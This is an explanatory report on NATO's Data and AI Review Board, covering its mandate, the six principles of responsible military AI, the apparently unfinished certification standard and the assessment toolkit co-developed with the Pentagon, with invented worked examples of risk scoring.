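# NATO's Data and AI Review Board and its responsible-AI certification standard

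## Why NATO created the board and what it may do (2021–2022)

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) is a NATO committee that works on the responsible use of artificial intelligence and data in defence. NATO's defence ministers agreed to create it on 13 October 2022, a year after they endorsed six principles for military AI. The board first met in February 2023. Its job is to turn those principles into standards, questionnaires and advice that a team can follow while it builds or buys an AI system.

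The reach of such a board depends on how NATO makes decisions and buys equipment. The member states, which NATO calls Allies, are sovereign. They make decisions by consensus in the North Atlantic Council and the committees under it, but each runs its own armed forces and buys its own weapons. NATO also has more than fifty bodies of its own, which it calls the NATO Enterprise: the headquarters in Brussels, the military commands, the agencies, and the schools and training centres. These bodies also use AI, but they are small compared with the defence ministries and armed forces of 32 countries.

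Ministers can therefore set rules for the Enterprise fairly directly, but a common rule for national forces works only if each government carries it out. NATO's January 2026 digital strategy (NATO, 2026) likewise directs Enterprise bodies to apply its principles but is mostly advisory for the nations. Advice leads to uneven implementation; the think tank CEPA, for example, notes that Allies agree on the importance of digital standards but differ in how they implement them.

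### The six principles

In October 2021 NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI Strategy and a policy on data exploitation, NATO's term for collecting, sharing and analysing data to support decisions. Through the strategy, NATO aimed to lead by example in the responsible use of AI, speed up its adoption, protect NATO's own AI technology, and guard against malicious use by others.

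In the summary of the strategy that NATO published, the Allies and NATO both commit themselves to six Principles of Responsible Use. The commitment covers the AI applications they develop or consider for deployment, at every stage of an application's life. In plain words, the principles are these:

- Lawfulness: people develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law where they apply.
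- Responsibility and accountability: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and responsibility rests clearly with human beings, so that someone can answer for the outcome.
- Explainability and traceability: the people concerned can understand an application to an appropriate degree and can examine the methods, sources and procedures behind it. NATO or national authorities have some means of verifying and validating it.
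- Reliability: every application has an explicit, well-defined use. Its safety, security and robustness undergo testing within that use for as long as it is in service, including through established NATO or national certification procedures.
- Governability: people use an application for its intended function, with appropriate interaction between human and machine. They can detect unintended consequences, and they can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.
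- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to minimise unintended bias, both in the application and in the data sets.

NATO based the six principles on its existing commitments and on the approaches of individual Allies, some of which had their own national principles. It described the six principles as a baseline that does not change existing legal obligations. The revised AI Strategy of July 2024 restates the principles, which NATO adopted in 2021.

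The six principles apply to all types of AI, so one short text has to cover both a program that drafts meeting notes and one that helps a drone find a vehicle. The drafters dealt with that range by using the word "appropriate" in three of the principles, which call for appropriate judgment, appropriate understanding, and appropriate interaction between human and machine. Lawyers can work with that word, but it is too vague for engineers to use as a specification.

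In October 2022, NATO was piloting AI in areas including imagery analysis, cyber defence and climate change. If a program marked military vehicles in satellite pictures, what made it "appropriately understandable" would depend on who was using the information. An analyst deciding whether to believe a mark may want a confidence score and the patch of image that triggered it. An investigator reconstructing a mistake six months later needs the version of the model, a record of its training data, and a log of who saw the result and what they did. A commander may want only the error rate in snow. The principle fits all three, but a developer can't apply it until someone decides which of these people count, what each must be able to find out, and what evidence would show that they can.

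Reliability needs to be defined in the same way, by specifying how many test images to use, from which terrain, and what share of misses to allow. The principles can also conflict. A simple model may be easier to explain but worse at finding vehicles, and the strategy doesn't rank the principles.

For some systems, the analyst's question may have no good answer. More than two years after ministers adopted the principles, NATO adviser Mimi Nguyen gave a public talk whose slides, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), listed among the main challenges that AI is "still a black box", which affects the trust of decision-makers, users and the public. Nguyen added that the technology was developing faster than the rules and standards for it.

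### From a promise to a board

In its 2021 strategy, NATO promised to put the principles into practice and listed a few ways to do so. AI test centres would develop best practices for Allies. NATO would carry out risk or impact assessments before deploying AI and work with international bodies that set AI standards. The published summary did not list a review board among these measures.

In mid-2022, Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, raised the idea of a board publicly at the AI Summit in London. TechInformed reported him saying that NATO was considering "a specific board or committee" to look at how its AI use cases, meaning its individual projects and experiments, were implementing the principles. Loutas also spoke of standards for processes and technology, test centres, including one in the UK, and software tools that could detect bias or stress-test a model. He said NATO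 could not develop such standards only internally and for its own use, and would have to work with standards organisations, Allies and partners.

The ministers made the decision on 13 October 2022. NATO said the board would govern the responsible development and use of AI and data "across the NATO Enterprise". Its first task would be to develop a user-friendly certification standard, including quality controls and risk mitigation, to help align new AI and data projects with the principles. NATO also expected the board to guide innovators and military users while a system was in development, when changes cost least.

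Along with this decision, allies approved a vision for NATO's digital transformation by 2030 and a plan for autonomous systems, which gave the board more work. In the plan's published summary, NATO commits to putting the principles into practice for AI-enabled autonomous systems, partly through the board. For lethal autonomous weapons, the plan also refers to guiding principles that the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed in 2019. NATO's own work is meant to complement whatever those parties agree, and the board does not negotiate weapons law itself.

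### Aims, functions and limits

On the day of the decision, NATO (2022) published a page headed "Summary of the establishment of the Board", which is the main public source on the mandate. In the summary, the DARB is a forum for Allies and the "focal point" of NATO's efforts to govern AI, and it contributes to those efforts by helping to put the principles into practice. This is a more modest role than the one in the announcement, which was of a board that would govern AI.

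NATO's public summary lists three aims for the board. The first is to build trust with the public, innovators, the soldiers and officials who will use AI, and the wider international community. The second is to guide adoption by translating the principles into standards and best practices, so that the Enterprise and the Allies have a common baseline for quality control and risk. The third is to give them a place to compare practices and exchange views.

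The board has three functions. Its "first line of effort" is to produce toolkits, which are sets of questions, templates and tools that lead a team through an assessment. NATO makes these for the NATO Enterprise and offers them to any interested Ally. The certification standard is part of this work. It was to be a process standard, covering how a team develops and manages a system rather than how well the finished product performs. The board was to draw on NATO projects and on the practices of outside groups, including companies, universities and civil society.

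The board's next function is to guide implementation inside NATO. This part of the summary contains the document's only obligations for people who run projects. Leaders of AI and data exploitation projects "will periodically complete self-assessments" of how well they adhere to the principles. Separately, "NATO Enterprise stakeholders" will ensure compliance with the certification standard, "once issued". Only the duty to comply depends on NATO issuing the standard.

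The board's remaining function is to give the Allies support that they can use voluntarily. It collects and shares what it learns from its other work, and Allies "may choose" to use the toolkits and follow the practices that the board recommends.

The summary leaves most details of self-assessment open, even within the Enterprise. "Periodically" could mean every quarter or every three years. The summary does not specify who reads a completed self-assessment, whether the board sees it, or what happens to a project with a poor one. A team knows its own system better than an outsider would and can fix faults early, but it also wants its project to go ahead, and the summary describes no outside examiner to correct for that.

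Under the 2026 digital strategy, NATO bodies should preferably obtain digital capabilities as services from industry or Allies. Failing that, they should adopt what NATO or a nation already owns, then buy off the shelf, and create something new only as a last resort. If AI follows that pattern, the project owner at a NATO agency will often have to assess a product whose training data and test records are held by a company or a national ministry. The 2022 summary does not require either to hand over those records, though an agency could write its own requirement into a contract.

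The mandate also limits the board, whose outputs must not raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". NATO argues that good practice and fast adoption help each other, because responsible methods produce systems that are safer, more reliable and better able to work together, which gives the Alliance an edge over its rivals. This is plausible when a system is so unreliable that its users would have sent it back anyway, but less so when a six-month test delays something commanders want now. The summary has no method for deciding when a barrier is necessary, and the instruction gives the board at least some reason to keep its requirements light.

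The summary does not give the DARB power to block a project, order changes to one, or punish a breach, and it doesn't specify a reporting line. By comparison, the 2026 digital strategy makes another NATO committee, the Digital Policy Committee, responsible for having progress measured and reported to the North Atlantic Council. Loutas described the board in slightly stronger terms in an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu, which the Philippine News Agency carried as *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. He said that the board provides guidance, sets limits and helps Allies exchange information. "Sets limits" goes beyond the summary, but the words are a reporter's paraphrase and may mean only written guidance. It is also possible that a fuller, unpublished mandate contains powers that the summary omits.

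The Allies endorsed the six principles in 2021 and remain committed to them, but using the board's method to show that a system meets them is voluntary. The strategy expressly allows an Ally to meet its commitment through its own national procedures. The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody at NATO has a stated right to check whether an Ally has done so.

NATO sometimes attaches conditions to national systems. Under the 2026 digital strategy, the advice to nations becomes mandatory when they join the shared networks for NATO-led operations, because the systems have to connect. The DARB summary contains no similar requirement for Allies to use the board's toolkits before bringing an AI tool to a NATO operation.

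This has become a practical concern for European governments. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia, says they assumed that AI-enabled weapons from the United States would keep complying with the common principles. According to the brief, the second Trump administration has since "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI Strategy. If that is right, the assumption depended on American policy, and the board's mandate gives it no means of enforcing the principles.

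NATO may not have been able to create a stronger board. All 30 member governments had to agree, and it is hard to imagine all of them giving an international committee a veto over their weapons programmes. A veto over the Enterprise's own projects would have been a much smaller concession, but the published mandate does not include that either.

### Who sits on the board

Each Ally nominates one person to the board. NATO had 30 members both when ministers made the decision and when the board first met, on 7 February 2023 (NATO, 2023). Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024, so the board now has 32 seats. There is no public record of whether every Ally has filled its seat.

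Nominees may come from government, universities, business or civil society. NATO lists fields ranging from computer science and engineering to law, philosophy and the social sciences, which suits principles that combine legal and technical duties. It is unclear from the summary whether nominees speak for their governments or serve as independent experts. NATO's web page *Innovation and technology adoption*, updated in November 2026, lists the DARB among the committees "with Allied representatives", which suggests that they speak for their governments.

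Public documents identify at least two of the board's members. One is Matthew Kuan Johnson, who served as the US representative while he was Chief of Responsible AI at the Pentagon, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's undated *Biography* of Johnson. The *Biography* also lists him as co-chair of the board's subgroup on assessments, toolkits and standards, and as chief architect of the Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit. Johnson therefore designed the Pentagon's toolkit and helped lead the group responsible for NATO's. He has a doctorate in philosophy and previously consulted for Google.

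The other is Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia and chief executive of the company Quintelligence. An undated *Curriculum Vitae* on the website of FBK, an Italian research foundation, lists him as representing Slovenia on the DARB and on AI bodies of the OECD and the Council of Europe. His nomination is evidence that at least one government used its freedom to nominate someone other than its own officials. It also gives the board a link to civilian work on AI rules, which the mandate calls for.

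No full list of members appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 32 seats belong to officials, how many to companies and how many, if any, to civil society. This omission is odd for a board whose first aim is to build public trust. The names of the board's chair and Johnson's co-chair also appear to be unpublished. The mandate refers to "subgroups", but only the one on assessments, toolkits and standards has a documented name and remit.

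## The certification standard: what was promised and what is known to exist (2023–2026)

The board started with the certification standard. On the day of the board's first meeting, 7 February 2023, NATO (2023) announced that the standard would be user-friendly, cover data exploitation as well as AI, and include quality controls. The board was to finish it by the end of the year. Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined the Alliance, had seats on the board as invitees. The other members were national representatives and NATO experts, including lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists.

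NATO wanted the standard to turn the six principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability. A team can demonstrate all three with fairly ordinary evidence, such as a working off switch, a log and a measured error rate. NATO did not list explainability, which shares a principle with traceability. It gave no reason, and the word "notably" means the standard could still cover the other principles. But traceability is easier to check than explainability, because a team can record which version of a model produced a result even if nobody can explain how the model reached it.

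The announcement also described a wider audience than the mandate does. NATO said the standard would help "industries and institutions across the Alliance", but the mandate requires only NATO's own bodies to comply, and only once NATO issues the standard. The two statements are compatible if the announcement was describing everyone who could use the standard, including those not required to. A Polish drone company, for instance, could follow the standard if it had access to the text, but would have little commercial reason to do so until a customer asked for it in a contract.

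### What a process standard can certify

The mandate calls for a process standard, which covers how people develop and manage a system. NATO already has process standards as well as standards for testing finished products, and the August 2026 edition of the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's catalogue of NATO standards in force lists both kinds. STANREC 4814 recommends an international standard on software life cycle processes, which include planning, writing, testing and maintaining a program. (A STANREC is a recommendation to the member states; a STANAG is an agreement that they undertake to implement.) AEP-2920 contains procedures for evaluating and classifying body armour against bullets and fragments, in which testers shoot at the armour and check what gets through. A process standard does not test the finished product in this way, so a software team can follow every recommended process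 and still deliver a bad program.

A process standard makes sense for AI partly because no single error rate would suit every type of AI that the six principles cover. Developers also update AI systems after delivery, so a test result may describe a version that nobody uses any more, while a rule requiring a new test after each update stays relevant. Some of the principles are also about people, and testing the software cannot establish which officer is responsible for its mistakes.

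The weakness shows up in a concrete case. The following one is an invented illustration. A team builds a tool that finds vehicles in satellite images, for use in northern Europe all year round. A process check asks the team for four things:

- a named owner who answers for the tool;
- documentation of the training data;
- a written test plan, with results;
- a way to switch the tool off.

The team has all four. Its documentation even states, correctly, that nearly all the training images show summer or autumn. Its test plan uses images of 1,000 vehicles and requires the tool to find at least 90% of them. The tool finds 912 of the 950 vehicles on bare ground and 20 of the 50 in snow. The total is 932, or about 93%, so the tool meets its target and the project passes the process check.

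Now someone runs a product test on snow-covered scenes alone, with 500 vehicles and a limit of 10% missed. If the tool does as badly as it did on the 50 snowy vehicles, it misses about 300 of the 500, or 60%, and fails. The team did not lie, but the snow results in its own test data were not visible in the average.

Conversely, a supplier might deliver a tool that finds 95% of vehicles in snow but have no record of where the training images came from. That tool would pass the product test and fail the process check. If it later made a mistake, an investigator would have little to work with.

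A carefully written process standard could catch the snow problem by requiring tests in every condition in which people will use the tool, with results reported separately for each. A reviewer could then see the 40% success rate in snow. The standard could also require a named person to set a minimum success rate and sign for it, but a pure process standard could not specify whether that minimum should be 60% or 95%. The board does not appear to have published a draft, so there is no way to tell how demanding its version was going to be.

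### Who does the checking

A process check also depends on who reviews the answers. In a self-assessment, the project's own team fills in the form, and the team in the snow example would honestly tick "test plan" because it has one. Certification normally means that a separate body examines the evidence against set criteria and can refuse the certificate. An outside examiner has more reason to ask why a tool for year-round use in northern Europe was tested on only 50 vehicles in snow. But an examiner who just confirms that the plan exists would also pass the project, so independence helps only if the examiner has the time and expertise to assess the evidence properly.

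Both civilian and military models exist for such certification. Through the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* programme, organisations can demonstrate that their AI systems meet ethical criteria. A catalogue from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists NATO's AQAP-2030, an April 2025 document on harmonising how national quality assurance authorities certify or confirm compliance with the Alliance's quality requirements. NATO therefore has some experience with a system in which government authorities check compliance and the Alliance tries to keep their methods consistent.

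NATO officials had also talked about outside verification of AI specifically. David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that principles "need to be verifiable as well". He described test centres, located alongside universities, where Allies developing AI for defence could have it verified using protocols and standards that NATO was setting.

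The board's mandate is vaguer. It leaves compliance with the standard to "NATO Enterprise stakeholders" and mentions neither a certifier nor a certificate. Those stakeholders could be an independent office or the same agency that runs the project, so the certification standard might have turned out to be a checklist that NATO bodies applied to their own work. Outside certification of military AI would be harder to organise. The examiners would need security clearances and access to other people's training data. Their work would also take time, and the board has instructions not to slow adoption unnecessarily.

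### After the deadline

At a media roundtable on 28 November 2023, van Weel said that work on the standard had been under way since February and that he still expected it to be complete by the end of the year, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023). He added that NATO would review its AI strategy in 2024, partly to deal with generative AI. His remarks seem to be the last public statement by a NATO official that gives a date for the standard.

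The end of 2023 passed without any apparent announcement that the standard was finished or late. On 23 May 2024, the NATO adviser Nguyen presented the board's aims in a public briefing. One was still to translate the principles into user-friendly "standards, assessments, toolkits and best practices". The mandate's version of that aim had mentioned only standards and best practices. Nguyen's slide of milestones includes the creation of the board in 2022, but no certification standard in 2023 or 2024. The slide mostly lists strategies and policies, so it might have omitted a technical standard even if one was finished. Still, a talk on responsible AI at NATO would have been a natural occasion to mention it.

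The Revised AI Strategy of July 2024 is stronger evidence because the Allies' leaders endorsed it and it deals directly with certification. The published summary lists NATO's desired outcomes, including "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and other tools for responsible adoption. "Growing" suggests that some already existed. But NATO also writes that it needs to better understand which testers, AI safety bodies and certification services are available and how mature they are. It could then "develop a baseline recommendation" of best practices in certification and in testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the technical checks that a system works as intended.

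About six months after the deadline, NATO was still finding out who could certify AI, and it planned to produce a recommendation, which is weaker than a standard. The summary mentions neither the board nor its certification standard. This may be because the passage is mainly about testing products, and the Allies might have wanted a baseline for that even if a process standard was already complete. But if that standard was complete, it is strange that a strategy that discusses certification omits it.

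The revised strategy also brought back something like van Weel's test centres. It states that Allied testing facilities need to be able to determine whether AI applications are safe to use and in line with the principles. NATO wants to use the test centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups, for this. There were 182 of them in 28 countries by March 2024, according to NATO's web page *Innovation and technology* (updated 30 November 2026). These centres could in principle run the snow test, but they would need to know what counts as a pass, which again raises the question of a common standard.

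By 2026 at least one outside commentator was describing the certification framework as still in development. Tessa McDermid, in *Encoded Bias*, an article for the NATO Association of Canada, writes that NATO "has yet to develop an overarching standard" for monitoring whether bias mitigation in military AI works. McDermid also mentions a 2026 paper from NATO's Science and Technology Organization that proposes a systematic way to assess AI systems against the six principles, but says the proposal leaves gaps in measurement, including a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping a model accurate. McDermid writes from outside the board and may know only what is public about its work.

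NATO's own timeline also suggests that no completed standard had been made public. The timeline, on a page updated on 30 November 2026, has an entry for February 2023, when the board met to start developing the standard, but none for its completion. It runs to July 2026 and includes events as minor as the launch of a web portal and a pilot catalogue of products, so it would probably also include a new Alliance-wide AI standard if one were public.

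### Could it exist under another name?

One source, the blockchain trade site CoinGeek, reported that the board "launched an AI certification standard" for institutions in the Alliance, but it gave no title, document number or date of issue. The claim appears to be a loose version of the February 2023 announcement. NATO Allied Command Transformation's copy of that announcement, headlined *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), shows that the board was only beginning the work.

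Two later NATO projects overlap with the standard and could be mistaken for it. One is the Data Quality Framework, which gives the Alliance a consistent way to assess and improve data throughout its life. *NATO releases framework to improve digital data quality* (Edwin O., 2025) reported on it in September 2025. The board's standard was also to cover data and quality controls, but a data quality framework would not establish whether a commander can switch a system off, and this one has no evident link to the board.

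The other project is part of the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which Allied leaders endorsed in June 2025 to get new technology into their forces within 24 months. Under this plan, NATO wants to help Allies test new products by creating "NATO standards of approval that build trust". These standards are for new technology in general and seem closer to product approval than to a check on how a team works. They may eventually do part of the job NATO gave the board in 2023, but NATO has not publicly connected the two.

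In the August 2026 catalogue of NATO standards from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, no title mentions artificial intelligence among the entries up to STANAG 3109 or the recommendations from STANREC 4744 to STANREC 7205. The nearest match is STANREC 4818, an engineering recommendation on making ground robots and their components work together. This is only a partial check, because those ranges leave out most of the agreements numbered from 3000 to 7000. The catalogue includes several secret and confidential supplements on naval warfare, so secrecy alone would not necessarily keep a title off the list. However, Ukraine is not a NATO member and may not receive every document.

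The board's standard might never have been meant for a catalogue of STANAGs and STANRECs, because those documents are addressed to member states and the board's standard binds only NATO's own bodies. NATO could put it into force with an unpublished internal directive.

The evidence makes it likely that the standard was not finished by mid-2024, or at least that NATO's leaders did not regard certification as settled. The evidence since then is thinner and consists mostly of an absence of announcements from NATO. The public record does not show whether the board is still drafting the standard, has dropped it, has moved its checks into the toolkit it developed with the Pentagon, or has issued a restricted version that NATO agencies use regularly.

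Whether the standard is restricted or was never issued matters most inside NATO. If the board never issued it, project owners there still have to assess themselves, but they have no certification standard to meet. For the companies NATO said it wanted to help, a restricted standard would be little more useful than an unfinished one, unless a NATO customer gave them a copy.

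## The assessment toolkit developed with the Pentagon (2023–2025)

There is better evidence for NATO's assessment toolkit than for its certification standard. On 20 February 2024, a year after the board first met, Johnson and Hanna's *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* listed "Developed version of Toolkit for NATO" among the Pentagon's work with partners. By August, Brooks's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* described it as a "co-developed NATO version". The first wording could mean that American staff adapted their own product and gave it to NATO, while the second implies that NATO staff shared the work.

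Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, told a conference in late October 2024 that the NATO version was based on the American one, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. He said his team had "mapped it to NATO's principles of responsible use" and to NATO's data and life cycle, among other things. He told the outlet that the NATO version was not public.

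Pentagon staff made all these statements without naming the DARB. Johnson co-chaired the board's subgroup on toolkits, so the board was probably the Pentagon's partner. It is unknown whether the board formally adopted the toolkit or whether any NATO project has used it.

The American original is public, however. The NATO version started from it, so the two probably share their main parts, though any particular question or scoring rule could differ.

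### How the American toolkit works

The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* is a web application. Its main parts are a set of questions covering a project from the first idea to daily use and a database of tools that help a team answer them. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced its public launch on 14 November 2023 in a news release also titled *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023). The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal authority of its own. But a US directive on autonomous weapons requires projects to show how they will stay consistent with the Pentagon's AI principles, and a team can use its toolkit records to show this.

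The toolkit's questions are based on a risk-scoring method, the Department of Defense's Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR). Assessors rate the likelihood of each risk as very unlikely (up to about 20%), unlikely (21–50%), likely (51–80%) or very likely (above 80%). They also rate its consequence as minor, modest, major or extreme, after agreeing what those words mean for their project. A matrix converts the two ratings into a score. For example, a likely risk with extreme consequences scores 12, and the score falls to 4 if the team makes the risk very unlikely. Both scores are consistent with multiplying the two ratings, each ranked from 1 to 4.

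The team then decides whether to accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid each risk, and scores the residual risk. It adds up the scores in each of six categories: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. If one AI system depends on another, it takes on part of the other's risk. With a dependency of 30%, a social score of 7 for the system it depends on adds 2.1 to its own social score.

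The decision maker chooses how much risk is acceptable. One sample rule in the guide requires every risk to score below 6, every category to total below 30, and no risk of harm to people or the environment. A project that misses its thresholds should go to a higher level for a decision on whether to field it. The Department does not intend the guide's questions as go/no-go criteria.

The scores are less precise than they look. "Very unlikely" covers both a 1% chance and a 20% chance, so a 20% chance of an extreme financial loss scores 4 and passes the sample rule. Splitting one risk into three can also raise a category's total without making the system more dangerous. The scores are more useful for deciding what to discuss first than for comparing two projects.

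The assessment itself is called SHIELD, after the initials of six activities that CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* lists in order:

- Set foundations: the team works out which laws and policies apply, whom the system will affect and which senior person answers for its risks.
- Hone operationalizations: it turns principles and worries into things it can measure.
- Improve and innovate: it reduces the problems it has found, and looks for ways to make the system better than the minimum.
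- Evaluate status: it tests how well those changes worked.
- Log for traceability: it checks that its records are in order and saves lessons for other projects.
- Detect via continuous monitoring: it watches for a decline in performance once people are using the system.

Statements of concern link these activities. Each one describes a risk or an opportunity in a sentence or two, with its estimated likelihood and impact, and the team updates it throughout the project. The Department of Defense's *examples of statements of concern* includes the concern that users will reuse and adapt the system. It suggests appointing people to monitor how others use the system and assessing each adaptation for risk.

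Some questions are labelled "GATE", and a team should deal with these before moving to the next stage of the project. The gates are recommendations, and each project may have to define what counts as passing. Users can filter the questions by job, so that a lawyer and a data scientist see different lists. For each item, the toolkit specifies who does the work, who gives final approval, who helps, whom to consult and whom to inform.

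The database has more than 70 tools, most of them open-source software from industry. CDAO does not endorse them, and staff still need the usual approval before installing one. For a program that detects objects, the Department of Defense suggests tools that estimate the model's uncertainty or flag images unlike those in its training data. It links these tools to the principle of governability but notes that they address only part of it. They do not, for example, give operators a way to switch the program off.

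### Five American principles and six NATO ones

The Pentagon adopted five AI principles in 2020, a year before NATO endorsed its six. The official mapping between the two sets is not public, but the texts are similar enough to compare directly.

| NATO principle | Nearest US principle | Main difference in the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | None | The US list has no separate principle on law |
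| Responsibility and accountability | Responsible | NATO names accountability explicitly |
| Explainability and traceability | Traceable | NATO adds verification by its own or national authorities |
| Reliability | Reliable | NATO refers to its own or national certification procedures |
| Governability | Governable | NATO adds appropriate interaction between human and machine |
| Bias mitigation | Equitable | NATO mentions data sets as well as applications |

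The toolkit covers the law even though lawfulness is not one of the five American principles. The Pentagon grounds all five in the US Constitution, federal law on the armed forces, the law of war and treaties. The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* sets out the toolkit's first stage, in which a team identifies the laws that apply to its project and records why. This stage was therefore an obvious place for lawfulness in the NATO version.

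Filling that place would take more work. American teams look up their obligations in GAMECHANGER, a database of the Pentagon's legal and policy requirements. That database would not be enough for a NATO agency whose system will serve officers from 32 countries, because those countries have different laws and treaty commitments.

The rest may have been easier to adapt. According to Johnson and Hanna, the tools database already had adjustable labels for principles, project stages and roles. The NATO version could be anything from the American toolkit with new labels to a substantial rewrite.

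### A translation tool, step by step

Suppose a NATO headquarters wants a tool that translates supply reports from Allies' languages into English. The case and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the American toolkit.

At the start, the team writes down what the tool is for (supply reports, not legal documents or targeting), names a senior owner and lists the people it will affect. These include Estonian units, so the team consults an Estonian logistics officer, who says that commercial translation programs often garble Estonian military abbreviations. The team writes a statement of concern: "The tool may mistranslate Estonian reports, and staff may send supplies to the wrong place." It puts the chance of this in a given month at 60%, which is "likely", and calls the consequence "major". If DAGR multiplies the two ranks, the score is 3 × 3 = 9.

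Next, the team examines the data. The Department of Defense wants teams to check at this stage whether they have undersampled any group and how they will measure error rates for different groups. Only 1% of the training text is Estonian. The team decides to count errors that change a sentence's meaning and sets a limit of 3% for every language. In a trial of 500 sentences per language, the tool makes 10 such errors in French (2%) and 60 in Estonian (12%).

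The team adds Estonian military text to the training data and tests again, finding 25 errors (5%), which is still over the limit. The team lowers its estimate of the monthly risk to 30%, which is "unlikely", and the score falls to 6. This still fails the sample rule that every risk must score below 6. As a safeguard, the team has an Estonian speaker check each report before anyone acts on it. In a trial, 5 errors in 500 sentences (1%) get past the checker. The team now puts the monthly risk at 10%, which is "very unlikely", and the score falls to 3.

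Before release, the Department of Defense has teams test a system in real working conditions, train its users and set up a way to report incidents. Here, the team tests with real reports, abbreviations included, and tells staff not to skip the Estonian check when they are busy. It also records the test results and keeps the previous version of the software in case it needs to revert.

The concern stays open once the tool is in service. Each month a bilingual officer checks a sample of the tool's raw Estonian output. After six months the supplier sends an update that improves the average across all languages but raises the Estonian error rate from 5% to 9%. The officer notices, and the team restores the old version.

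Answering these questions would also have revealed that the satellite tool failed in snow. But the outcome still depends on the team. If the team had set the limit at 15%, the first version would have passed with paperwork that looked just as complete. If nobody had spoken to an Estonian, the concern might never have been listed.

### Can one country rely on another's assessment?

Johnson's main argument for sharing the toolkit was speed. The Pentagon wants to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons with those of its allies, an effort called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Johnson told Breaking Defense's conference audience that if an ally certifies an AI model through a process aligned with the American one, the United States "may not have to run it through our process", an arrangement he called "reciprocity". If ten countries want the same system and accept a single assessment,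 they could avoid nine others.

Aligned processes do not guarantee comparable results. Suppose Portugal carefully assesses the translation tool and rightly approves it for its own staff, who never read Estonian reports. If Estonia accepts that approval without looking further, it gets a tool that translates Estonian badly. Estonia needs the error rates for each language as well as Portugal's verdict.

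Thresholds cause a similar problem, because the American toolkit leaves them to each project or decision maker. If Portugal accepts residual risks below 10 and Estonia only those below 6, a score of 6 passes in Portugal but fails in Estonia. The score itself also depends on judgment, since a team that estimates the likelihood of a major risk at 45% gives it a 6, while one that estimates 55% gives it a 9. Estonia would have to trust that the Portuguese team, which wanted its project to go ahead, hadn't favored the lower estimate.

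To establish that trust, Estonia could retest a sample of the results, or both countries could accept an outside examiner. Either option requires access to evidence that may be classified or belong to the supplier. The toolkit helps by putting the evidence in a common format, and users can export their work, but it does not certify anything. Even in the United States, a completed DAGR assessment does not give a system authority to operate.

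A more modest benefit is more plausible. If Portugal's file includes results for all the languages, Estonia can see which tests to skip and spend its time on Estonian. That is still faster than starting from nothing, and Estonia doesn't have to accept Portugal's view of acceptable risk.

Brooks said the Pentagon planned to hold tabletop exercises and technical exchanges on the toolkit with key allies. Such an exercise could test Johnson's argument fairly easily by giving two national teams the same system and checking whether they find the same concerns and reach similar scores. No results from such an exercise seem to be public.

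### The toolkit since late 2024

On 11 December 2024 the Pentagon launched a version of the toolkit for generative AI, described in CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The NATO version already existed by February 2024, so its first edition could not have drawn on the finished generative one. This matters even for the translation example, because a tool built on a large language model can invent a sentence that was not in the original. NATO may have added questions about such faults since then, but there is no public sign of any update.

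The American office had a responsible-AI unit in February 2025, according to its organisation chart (CDAO, 2025). That August the deputy secretary of defense, to whom the office had reported directly, moved the whole office under the department's research and engineering chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

Johnson's slides *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, published in September 2025, still listed Johnson as Chief of Responsible AI. By then, Johnson was presenting the toolkit mainly as a way to make AI reliable and get soldiers to trust it. The filter for the most essential questions had been renamed from "GATE" to "Rapid Deployment Toolkit". The slides also no longer listed ethical principles among the ways to filter questions, but the list ended in "etc.", so that option may still have existed.

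The toolkit's name also changed. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy had a section redefining "responsible AI". On one undated page, the web application is called the "Reliable" AI Toolkit, which keeps the initials. On another, CDAO calls it the AI Assurance Toolkit, in text nearly identical to an earlier description of the Responsible AI Toolkit. The newer text still refers to the department's AI ethical principles, but CDAO's earlier offer of help with "potential risks and ethical considerations" now mentions only the risks. The similar wording suggests that the toolkit was renamed rather than replaced, though no announcement of the change seems to be public.

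In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only two leaders and that spokespersons would not describe its current structure. Its head, Cameron Stanley, has said that existing programmes and partnerships will continue, but it is unclear whether that includes the responsible-AI team or its work with NATO.

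The effect of the American changes on NATO depends on who maintains its version of the toolkit. If NATO holds its own copy, the changes need not alter it, but NATO would have to write any updates itself. If the Pentagon still hosts or edits NATO's version, the changes could carry over. Neither side has publicly said which arrangement applies.

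## Evidence that the board has changed anything (2024–2026)

Evidence about the DARB has to cover four separate questions: whether it produced anything, such as a toolkit, whether anyone used it, whether that changed a decision, and whether systems improved. Teams may fill in every form and then build what they had already planned. Even when an assessment changes a decision, the resulting system isn't necessarily safer or more lawful.

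### What the board has produced and where it stands

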